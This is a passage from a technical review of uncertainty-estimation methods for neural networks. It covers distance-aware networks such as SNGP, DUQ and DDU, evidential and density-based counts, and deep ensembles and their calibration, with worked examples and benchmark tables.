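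Distribution shift can cause the opposite problem, in which an input has many neighbours but the wrong ones. If fog barely changes an image's representation, a local method will calibrate the foggy image using the classifier's accuracy on clear images, which may be higher than its accuracy on foggy ones.

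## Networks built to lower confidence with distance

Most of the methods above measure distance in the representation that ordinary training produces. If a network gives a shoe the same representation as a digit, no neighbour search or density model can tell them apart. Another group of methods changes the network itself. Developers train it to represent dissimilar inputs differently, then make its output depend on how far an input lies from the training data.

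### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the representations of familiar ones. In its example, a classifier receives two measurements, each usually between −3 and 3. Apart from occasional noise, the label depends only on whether the first measurement is positive, so the best classifier ignores the second. It gives (1, 1000) the same answer as (1, 0), although the training data contain nothing like (1, 1000).

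Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second measurement is. A value of 1,000 deserves a warning if it is a patient's test result, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels would be the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the classifier should ignore the measurement.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to neural collapse, in which training pulls each class's representations towards a single point. This erases the differences that would mark an input as unusual.

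### Keeping inputs apart

The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. Write h(x) for the representation of x and d for the distance between two inputs. The condition is

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Suppose L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2. Two inputs that are 10 apart then have representations between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the representation far. An upper limit is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every input the same representation satisfies it perfectly. Mathematicians call the two-sided condition bi-Lipschitz.

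In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) aim to meet this condition by applying spectral normalisation to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g multiplies distances by at most α, and α is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. The block therefore multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

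The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down to a norm of c if the estimate exceeds c, a chosen limit. For example, if the norm is 3 and the limit is 0.9, the method multiplies all the weights by 0.3.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the network could still shrink a distance to 1/4,096 of its size or stretch it 130 times. With α = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 3.1 times, but each block can then do little more than copy its input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats c as a setting to tune on validation data. If c is 1 or more, the paper's proof no longer gives a positive lower limit on distances. The proof also assumes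 that the representation has as many dimensions as the input, whereas most image classifiers compress their inputs, so spectral normalisation encourages a network to preserve distances but does not ensure it.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a small upper limit makes collapse worse because it pulls the network's outputs closer to their average. However, if all distances shrink by the same factor, a method that adapts to the new scale can still separate the inputs.

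### A Gaussian process as the last layer

Keeping inputs apart affects confidence only if the output layer uses the distances between them. With an ordinary output layer, confidence depends instead on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. Liu, Lin and colleagues replace this layer with a Gaussian process and call the whole method spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

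A Gaussian process gives each logit a mean and a variance. It assumes that the logits of two inputs have a correlation of exp(−distance²/2), so an observation carries information about nearby inputs and almost none about distant ones. With one noise-free observation and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance d is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²)

The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. It hardly changes beyond that, so it can be used to tell whether an input is near or far, but not how far away a distant input is.

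An exact Gaussian process is impractical for large data sets, because the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP approximates it with random features. It converts the representation h into 1,024 numbers of the form cos(b − w·h), apart from a scaling factor, where w and b are random values that stay fixed. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, and developers train the weights together with the rest of the network. During the last pass through the training data, they also calculate how precisely the data determine the weights. For two classes,

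Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

variance for a new input = φᵀΣφ

where φ is the list of random features, pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i, and τ sets the starting uncertainty. The variance is small when the training set contains many examples with similar features. It also depends on the predictions themselves. An example with a probability of 0.5 contributes with a weight of 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.99 contributes with a weight of only 0.01.

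The variance v then flattens the probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(logits / √(1 + πv/8))

For the digit network's logits of 4, 3 and 1, a variance of 0 leaves the confidence at 0.71. A variance of 20 divides the logits by 2.98 and lowers it to 0.48. The square root acts as a temperature for that input, like S(x) in density-aware calibration.

SNGP avoids the ever-rising confidence that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. It computes its logits from cosines, which always lie between −1 and 1, so the logits cannot grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data. But they need not shrink to zero either. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the exact Gaussian process returned to zero away from the data, while the random-feature approximation kept fluctuating slightly because cosines repeat.

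### The worst-case argument for distance

Liu and colleagues use a worst-case argument to show why a network needs to measure how far an input is from its training data. They look for the probabilities that give the best proper score, such as the Brier score, over all possible inputs. Training provides no information about labels outside the familiar domain, so for inputs there they minimise the worst score that any true labels could produce.

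Suppose the digit network gives an unfamiliar input probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If the third class turned out to be right, the Brier score would be 1.50. An even split, which Bui and Liu also proved to be the safest answer, scores 0.67 whichever class is right. The best answer overall is therefore a mixture:

probability of class k = P(familiar) × trained probability + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

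The confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.67 if the input has a 90% chance of being familiar, and to 0.37 if that chance is 10%.

This formula requires an estimate of whether the input is familiar. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good uncertainty estimate must increase with distance from the training data, a property they call distance awareness. This conclusion is less secure than the formula, because a more distant input isn't always less familiar. Their definition uses the average distance to all the training data. In the earlier example with four reference examples, input A lies in the gap between two pairs, at an average distance of 2.24. Input B lies midway between two examples, but its average distance is 2.56, so a model that followed the definition exactly would be more certain about A.

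Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting probability evenly among the known classes makes little sense for a picture of a pickup truck when one of those classes is "truck".

### SNGP beside a deep ensemble

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a deep ensemble of ten networks. The table lists their ECEs and those of a network with the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation. The last row gives results from a test on requests to a chatbot, some of which concern none of the 150 services it supports.

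| Test data | Ordinary network | Gaussian-process layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 0.153 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100-C (corrupted) | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
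| Chatbot requests | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

SNGP runs only one network, but it was about as well calibrated as the ensemble, and much better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The ensemble was more accurate, with 77.9% on ImageNet compared with SNGP's 76.1%, and had a lower NLL there (0.857 vs. 0.93).

The two methods also differed in which unfamiliar images they detected better. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.947 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, the ensemble did better, with 0.914 compared with 0.902 for SNGP. The same pattern appeared for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

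On images, almost all of SNGP's gain came from the Gaussian-process layer. Adding spectral normalisation changed ECE by at most 0.004, so these results are weak evidence that preserving distance helps. Spectral normalisation mattered more for the chatbot, where it reduced ECE from 0.075 to 0.014 and raised the AUROC for detecting unknown requests from 0.941 to 0.969.

Some of the gain may also come from ordinary rescaling. The researchers set the overall size of SNGP's variance by minimising NLL on held-out data. They note that this setting works much like a temperature, but the comparison includes no temperature-scaled network.

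### Distance to class centres

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give each class c a centre e_c and its own weight matrix W_c, and calculate

K_c = exp(−mean squared difference between W_c h(x) and e_c / 2σ²)

The network predicts the class with the highest K, and that value is its certainty. With σ = 0.1, a mean squared difference of 0.01 gives a K of 0.61, and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. The values do not have to add up to 1, so a shoe that is far from every digit's centre can get a low value for every class.

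To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise the network during training when the sum of the K values changes too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only fast changes left regions of high certainty far from the data. They say their explanation is speculative. The penalty controls the change in one direction at each input, so in principle the network could still be insensitive to changes in every other direction. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) addresses this by building both distance limits into the network and using it in DUQ without the penalty.

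DUQ distinguished familiar clothing images from unfamiliar digits with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.861 for an ensemble of five networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DUQ reached 0.927 and the ensemble 0.933. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC on the second pair fell to 0.861, below the 0.906 of an ordinary network. But the penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each training pass take about four times as long.

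DUQ's certainty is not a calibrated probability, and van Amersfoort and colleagues leave calibrating it to future work. It also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that a blurred stroke lies between the centres for "1" and "7". Because K falls steeply with distance, the stroke can get a low value for both, as a picture of a shoe would. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, likewise treats DUQ's output as a measure of total uncertainty.

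### Density for the shoe, entropy for the stroke

Mukhoti and colleagues designed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) to keep the two kinds apart. They train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Afterwards, they fit one Gaussian to the representations of each class, with its own covariance matrix, and add the Gaussians in proportion to how common the classes are:

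density of z = Σ over classes of P(class) × Gaussian density of z for that class

Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and DDU then ignores the softmax. If density is high, softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. The stroke should therefore have high density and high entropy, while the shoe should have low density, whatever its entropy.

Whether density separates digits from clothing depends on the network. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on clear and ambiguous digits. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped for LeNet and another network without these constraints, but not for a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. The average density of test digits rose as the training set grew, which is what one would expect if low density reflects missing knowledge.

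DDU matched deep ensembles on several detection tests and outperformed DUQ and SNGP, which suggests that detection does not require a special output layer. However, DDU does not produce a single confidence score. Its Gaussians can also provide class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues found these less accurate than the softmax, with a much worse ECE. Anyone who needs a single score must still combine density with softmax confidence, for example through the abstain option in unified uncertainty calibration.

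### Good detection, poor ranking under gradual shift

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that most of these methods detect foreign inputs well but are poorly calibrated when familiar images gradually change. They argue that tests such as separating digits from shoes had hidden this weakness, because a method can pass them without any information about which predictions are right.

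Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well a method's score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. They use this looser definition, rather than agreement between confidence and accuracy, because most of these methods do not produce probabilities. The table gives the AUROCs for this ranking, calculated over clean and shifted images together. In the two driving tests, the network labels every pixel. Cityscapes-C contains corrupted street photographs, and CARLA-C contains simulated scenes with fading daylight and increasing rain.

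| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and on CARLA-C the density it estimated was slightly higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10-C and failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on the driving images. Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only one of these methods that consistently beat softmax entropy, although the two scored almost the same on CARLA-C.

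They attribute the difference to SNGP's use of the network's predictions. A density describes where the representation lies, which also depends on details that don't affect whether the answer is right. The scene at dusk may look unusual even though the network still recognises the road.

The test is somewhat unfair to DDU because it scores the density alone. Mukhoti and colleagues intended softmax entropy to cover ambiguous familiar inputs, so the test penalizes the density for missing errors it was not meant to find. But a ranking below chance is still a failure, and no increasing function of the density can correct it, so rescaling cannot turn the density into an informative confidence.

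Postels and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 180° and found no clear improvement from stronger distance-preserving regularisation in DUQ, SNGP or DDU. They suspect that the regularisation preserves the wrong distance, because Euclidean distance between images is a poor measure of how much their content differs.

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann replied that better training and larger networks can improve such methods. They tested one method based on density and one based on a Gaussian process. Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 improved the density method's Brier score on CIFAR-100 from 0.343 to 0.237. Part of that gain came from higher accuracy, which rose from 76.3% to 84.2%. These scores are for familiar images, so they are not evidence against the objection about gradual shift.

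Their results on distance preservation partly support the critics. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and improved detection on simple tasks, but not significantly on harder ones such as CIFAR-100. They also lowered accuracy under shift. For example, a network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured ones if it had to preserve colour in its representation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still cites Postels and colleagues to warn that the reliability of these methods depends on the architecture and training.

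### Probabilities as counts of evidence

Evidential networks express epistemic uncertainty through the amount of evidence behind a probability. For each class k, the network produces a count nₖ, as if it had seen that many examples of the class near the input. With a prior of one count per class,

probability of class k = (nₖ + 1) / (N + K)

where N is the total of the counts and K is the number of classes. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the probabilities themselves are. A summary called vacuity is the share of the total that comes from the prior, K / (N + K).

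Suppose two classes have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. With 100 counts, the probability of the first class is (80 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.79, close to its share. With a single count, it is (0.8 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.60, because the prior outweighs the evidence. The table also gives the standard deviation of that probability under the Dirichlet distribution and includes two cases that resemble the stroke and the shoe.

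| Evidence | Probabilities | Standard deviation | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 counts | 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 counts | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 50 and 50 counts (stroke) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No counts (shoe) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The stroke and the shoe have the same confidence but very different vacuity. This separation is useful only if the counts reflect how much relevant data the network was trained on.

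In standard evidential training, they do not. The training loss has one term that rewards fitting the labels and another, multiplied by λ, that pulls the counts towards zero. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove that for a flexible enough network the best possible counts are

nₖ = P(class k | x) / λ

so they add up to 1/λ at every input. With λ = 0.01 the network reports 100 counts, and with λ = 1 it reports one. The difference between the first two rows of the table would then come from the developer's choice of λ, and more training data would not change it. The result concerns inputs that the training distribution covers. Far from them, the loss does not constrain the counts at all.

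Carlotti and colleagues cite earlier critiques that reach similar conclusions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2022 that minimising such a loss leaves uncertainty about the probabilities even with unlimited data. In 2023 they proved that no loss function of this kind can make reporting epistemic uncertainty faithfully the best strategy. Shen and colleagues (2024) traced the reported uncertainty to the regularisation setting. A likely reason is that a label gives information about how probable each class is, but not about how uncertain the network's estimate of that probability should be.

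### Counts taken from density

Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, derive the counts from the density of the training data. They fit a separate normalising flow to the representations of each class. DIP-EDL, the method that Carlotti and colleagues propose, uses one density for all the data and an ordinary classifier. With n training examples, the formulas are

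Posterior Networks: nₖ = n × P(class k) × density of the representation within class k

DIP-EDL: nₖ = n × density of x × P(class k | x)

By Bayes' rule, the two products are equal if they use the same representation and every term is exact, but developers must estimate different terms for each. Posterior Networks learn the representation and all the densities together. Postels and colleagues found this training so unstable that the representation could have at most ten dimensions, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for an ordinary network. DIP-EDL trains its two parts separately, so the classifier can even be a random forest.

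Carlotti and colleagues compared both methods with a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. They scored predictions on familiar images against the true labels and predictions on unfamiliar images against equal probabilities for all classes.

| Measure | Posterior Network | DIP-EDL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.262 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.776 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
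| AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | 0.769 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| Brier score, house numbers | 0.473 | 0.111 | 0.420 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-100 images | 0.461 | 0.325 | 0.522 |

DIP-EDL detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble, and its predictions on them were much closer to an even split, but it had a worse Brier score on familiar images. DIP-EDL is designed to predict an even split when density is low, so scoring by closeness to an even split favours it. The unfamiliar images all come from new data sets, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would handle gradual corruption.

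Density-based counts avoid the central criticism of evidential training because their total varies with the input and grows with the number of training examples, instead of always being 1/λ. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the uncertainty disappears as the data grow if the density and the class probabilities both converge to their true values. Multiplying by n also helps with the rare coins in the earlier example, since their count rises with the number of tosses even though their share stays the same.

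But turning a density into a count requires choosing the size of the region to count in, so the scale of the counts is still a choice, as λ was. When Carlotti and colleagues left out the factor n, the Brier score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.098 to 0.765, close to the 0.9 that equal probabilities for all ten classes would give, while accuracy and AUROC stayed the same. Leaving out the density instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.083, but reduced detection to chance.

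Even with the right scale, the counts can be high for a wrong prediction, as when fog barely changes an image's representation.

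## Disagreement among an ensemble of models

Posterior Networks and DIP-EDL estimate a density to find where training data are scarce. An ensemble can respond to scarce data without estimating a distance or density. Developers train several models on the same task and compare their answers. The models tend to agree where training examples are plentiful, because every model has to fit those examples, but they can differ where there are none.

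### Why members differ away from the data

Suppose each member of an ensemble computes a logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. Two members end up with w₁ = 1, but one has w₂ = 0.01 and the other has w₂ = −0.01. At (1, 0), both logits are 1, so the members agree. At (1, 1000), the logits are 11 and −9, so the members give opposite answers with near certainty, and their average probability is about 0.5.

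The amount of disagreement also depends on the starting weights. If w₂ started at 0.001 in one member and −0.001 in the other, the logits at (1, 1000) would be 2 and 0, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.50. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, would shrink w₂ towards 0 in both members. The members would then agree at (1, 1000), although the training data contain nothing like it.

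Young proves more general versions of both results. If the training objective has a single best solution, all members approach it and their disagreement vanishes, even where data is missing. If there is no single best solution, disagreement among linear models reflects the spread of their starting weights. When that spread is a tenth of what a Bayesian prior would require, the variance among members is 100 times too small. Real training stops early and falls between these two cases. Disagreement can therefore indicate missing data, but its size has no fixed meaning until developers calibrate it.

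### The deep-ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the standard method. Developers train several networks with a proper scoring rule, such as negative log-likelihood, giving each network different random initial weights and a different shuffle of the training data, and then average the networks' probabilities. The paper recommends five networks. It also suggests optionally training on slightly altered copies of the inputs, though the benefit of doing so on images of house numbers shrank as the ensemble grew.

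Every network in the ensemble trains on the whole training set. An older technique called bagging gives each network a random sample, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, because each example has about a 37% chance of never being drawn. Bagging made the results worse. Neural networks benefit from training on the full set, and their random starting weights already make them differ.

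On ImageNet, one network had an error of 22.2% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.959. Five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten to 18.7% and 0.789, so the first five gave most of the benefit. In another test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that don't resemble any digit.

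### Splitting the entropy

Averaging the probabilities hides whether the members disagreed or were all unsure. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, sets out the usual way to separate the two, which uses the entropy H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ:

H(average of the members' probabilities) = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much the predicted class depends on which member makes the prediction. It is 0 when all members give the same probabilities. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

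| Probabilities from two members | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.9/0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Ideally, the shoe would produce the top row and the blurred stroke the middle row. Both rows average to 0.5/0.5, so the ensemble's confidence is the same, and only the mutual information distinguishes them. The bottom row could come from a clear digit or from a shoe that both members mistake for the same digit.

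Researchers usually treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. Heiss and colleagues point out that this fails when the models are too simple. Linear models fitted to a strongly curved relationship would all make much the same error, which would then be mistaken for noise in the data. Heiss and colleagues argue that flexible enough models avoid this problem.

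### Random forests as neighbour averages

In a random forest, the link to neighbours is exact. Each decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and predicts from the labels of the training examples in the leaf where an input lands. *Supervised similarity learning for corporate bonds using Random Forest proximities* (2022) describes these examples as the input's nearest neighbours. Averaging over T trees gives each training example a weight:

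weight of example i = (1/T) × Σ over trees of (1 if i shares the input's leaf, otherwise 0) / (examples in that leaf)

Suppose a forest has two trees. In one, the input's leaf holds four examples, three of them labelled "1". In the other, it holds two examples, both labelled "1". The forest's probability for "1" is (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. An example that appears in both leaves has a weight of (1/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.375.

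*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) credits Lin and Jeon (2006) with observing that forests are adaptive nearest-neighbour methods, and extends this to boosting and other ensembles. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves that a weighted vote among neighbours exactly reproduces a forest's predictions for training examples, when each tree votes only on examples it was not trained on. "Adaptive" means that the labels shape the neighbourhoods. As *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains, two inputs are near each other if they often share a leaf, and the trees choose their splits to predict the label. A feature that does not help predict the label therefore has little effect on which inputs count as neighbours.

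The weights add up to 1 for any input, and the outermost leaves extend indefinitely. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10 in the training data, and class A has values above 7. The trees place their splits at slightly different points between 6.5 and 7.5. They disagree at a value of 7, but they all vote for A at 1,000 because that value lies above every split. Trees like these disagree near the boundary between classes rather than on inputs far from the data. This is probably why the random forest that Green and colleagues tested was often confident on images of pure noise.

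### Tests under distribution shift

The comparison that established deep ensembles as a standard dates from 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks against several alternatives. One was dropout, which runs a single network many times with random units switched off and averages the results. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over shifted versions of each data set. The researchers shifted Criteo, a set of 37 million records of online advertisements, by replacing categories at random.

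| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

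The ensemble's advantage on images was largest under heavy corruption. On the advertisements it had the lowest median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than a single network's. The researchers also tested networks with twice as many filters, to check whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift.

The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, though it adds that their advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) was less favourable, finding that separately trained graph networks learn nearly the same function. The members agreed even under shifts that made their errors grow, and averaging them improved the negative log-likelihood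 (NLL) by less than 3%. The paper attributes this partly to the smoothing that such networks apply across linked nodes.

*Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) predicted how much plant matter a forest contains. Training an ensemble of five networks took 1,435 seconds, compared with 146 for an attentive neural process, a single model that predicts from a set of measured points. The ensemble was also worse calibrated, with a typical error 1.76 times as large as it predicted. This result comes from a regression task on one kind of data, so it shows only that an ensemble is not always the best choice.

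### One large network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether the benefits of ensembles come from disagreement. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, which equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. For example, if two members give 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, their average Brier score is 0.82 and the ensemble's is 0.50, whichever class is right. The difference, 0.32, is the summed variance.

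Researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on new and corrupted images of the same classes. As expected, members disagreed more on these shifted images than on familiar ones, but they were also individually less certain. When familiar and shifted images had the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical. Disagreement therefore added almost no information beyond that average about whether an image was shifted.

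A larger network improved on much the same images as an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single network four times as wide had almost the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer version of its test set. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer test set. Across many models, ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks that performed equally well on data like the training data.

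This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found no benefit from widening their networks. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues compared each ensemble with single networks of equal performance, while Ovadia and colleagues only doubled the width. Abe and colleagues also concede that a single network as good as the ensemble is not always easy to train. Their shifted images all belonged to known classes, so the result is weak evidence on whether disagreement helps with an image from an unknown class, such as a shoe.

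Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a similar result in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* for regression models that fit only the last layer on top of random features. When each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is then the expected squared difference between a member and that wide model. This variance measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which may not match how scarce the training data is nearby.

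### Disagreement in larger models

If a wide network already acts like an average of many smaller ones, several wide networks should disagree less. Kirsch first tested this with explicit averages. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged each group's predictions and measured the disagreement between groups. The averages of larger groups were more alike, as the means of larger samples are. If the members' probabilities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.20, averages of 12 members have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With larger groups, disagreement was also slightly worse at separating house numbers from images like those in the training data.

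He then trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and increased the networks' width. Accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement fell on digits, ambiguous digits and clothing, but it separated clothing from digits slightly better than before. Disagreement can therefore shrink without ranking inputs any worse, although a threshold or correction fitted to narrower networks would no longer suit wider ones.

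Kirsch suggests that wide networks contain hidden ensembles. By switching off different sets of weights in one wide network, he found ten different sub-networks that disagreed almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. But the sub-networks detected clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy did. Results on larger pretrained image classifiers were mixed. Kirsch notes that the shrinking disagreement could have other explanations.

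More recent evidence shows that disagreement among language models declines slowly as the models get larger. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the error that a perfect model would avoid into two parts. The first is the loss that combining the members removes, which measures their disagreement. The second is the error that remains, including every mistake the members share. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error, though a large part still does not show up as disagreement. The exact share depends on an estimate of how predictable text is, which nobody knows precisely.

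The models disagreed more on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text, as one would expect if disagreement reflects how unfamiliar the text is. But when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own set of small models, disagreement hardly changed with more training data after an initial phase. That fits poorly with the idea that disagreement measures ignorance that more data would remove.

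### Calibrating after averaging

Averaging well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose three members with independent errors each classify inputs into two classes, are right 80% of the time and always give a confidence of 0.8. When all three agree, which happens for 52% of inputs, the average confidence is 0.8, but the answer is right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the average confidence in the majority's answer is 0.6, but that answer is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 0.70.

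When ensemble members with independent errors agree, their agreement is extra evidence, so the ensemble should be more confident than any one of them. Averaging their confidences cannot produce this increase, because an average never exceeds the highest value in it. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) prove that if each member's average confidence matches its accuracy, and the ensemble's does too, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than its average member must therefore be underconfident overall.

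Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show how large the effect can be on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Individual networks, temperature scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
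| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging, which lowers confidence, corrected part of their error. Once temperature scaling had removed the overconfidence, averaging raised the ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. Fitting one temperature to the average kept the gain in accuracy and brought the ECE down to 0.034. Lower confidence therefore accounts for some of the improvement in ECE that many comparisons find for uncalibrated ensembles, so that improvement does not prove that the models' disagreement carries useful information.

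An ensemble's underconfidence grows with its number of members. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen. Fitting a temperature after averaging the members' predictions reduced the ECE to about 0.03 for both ensembles.

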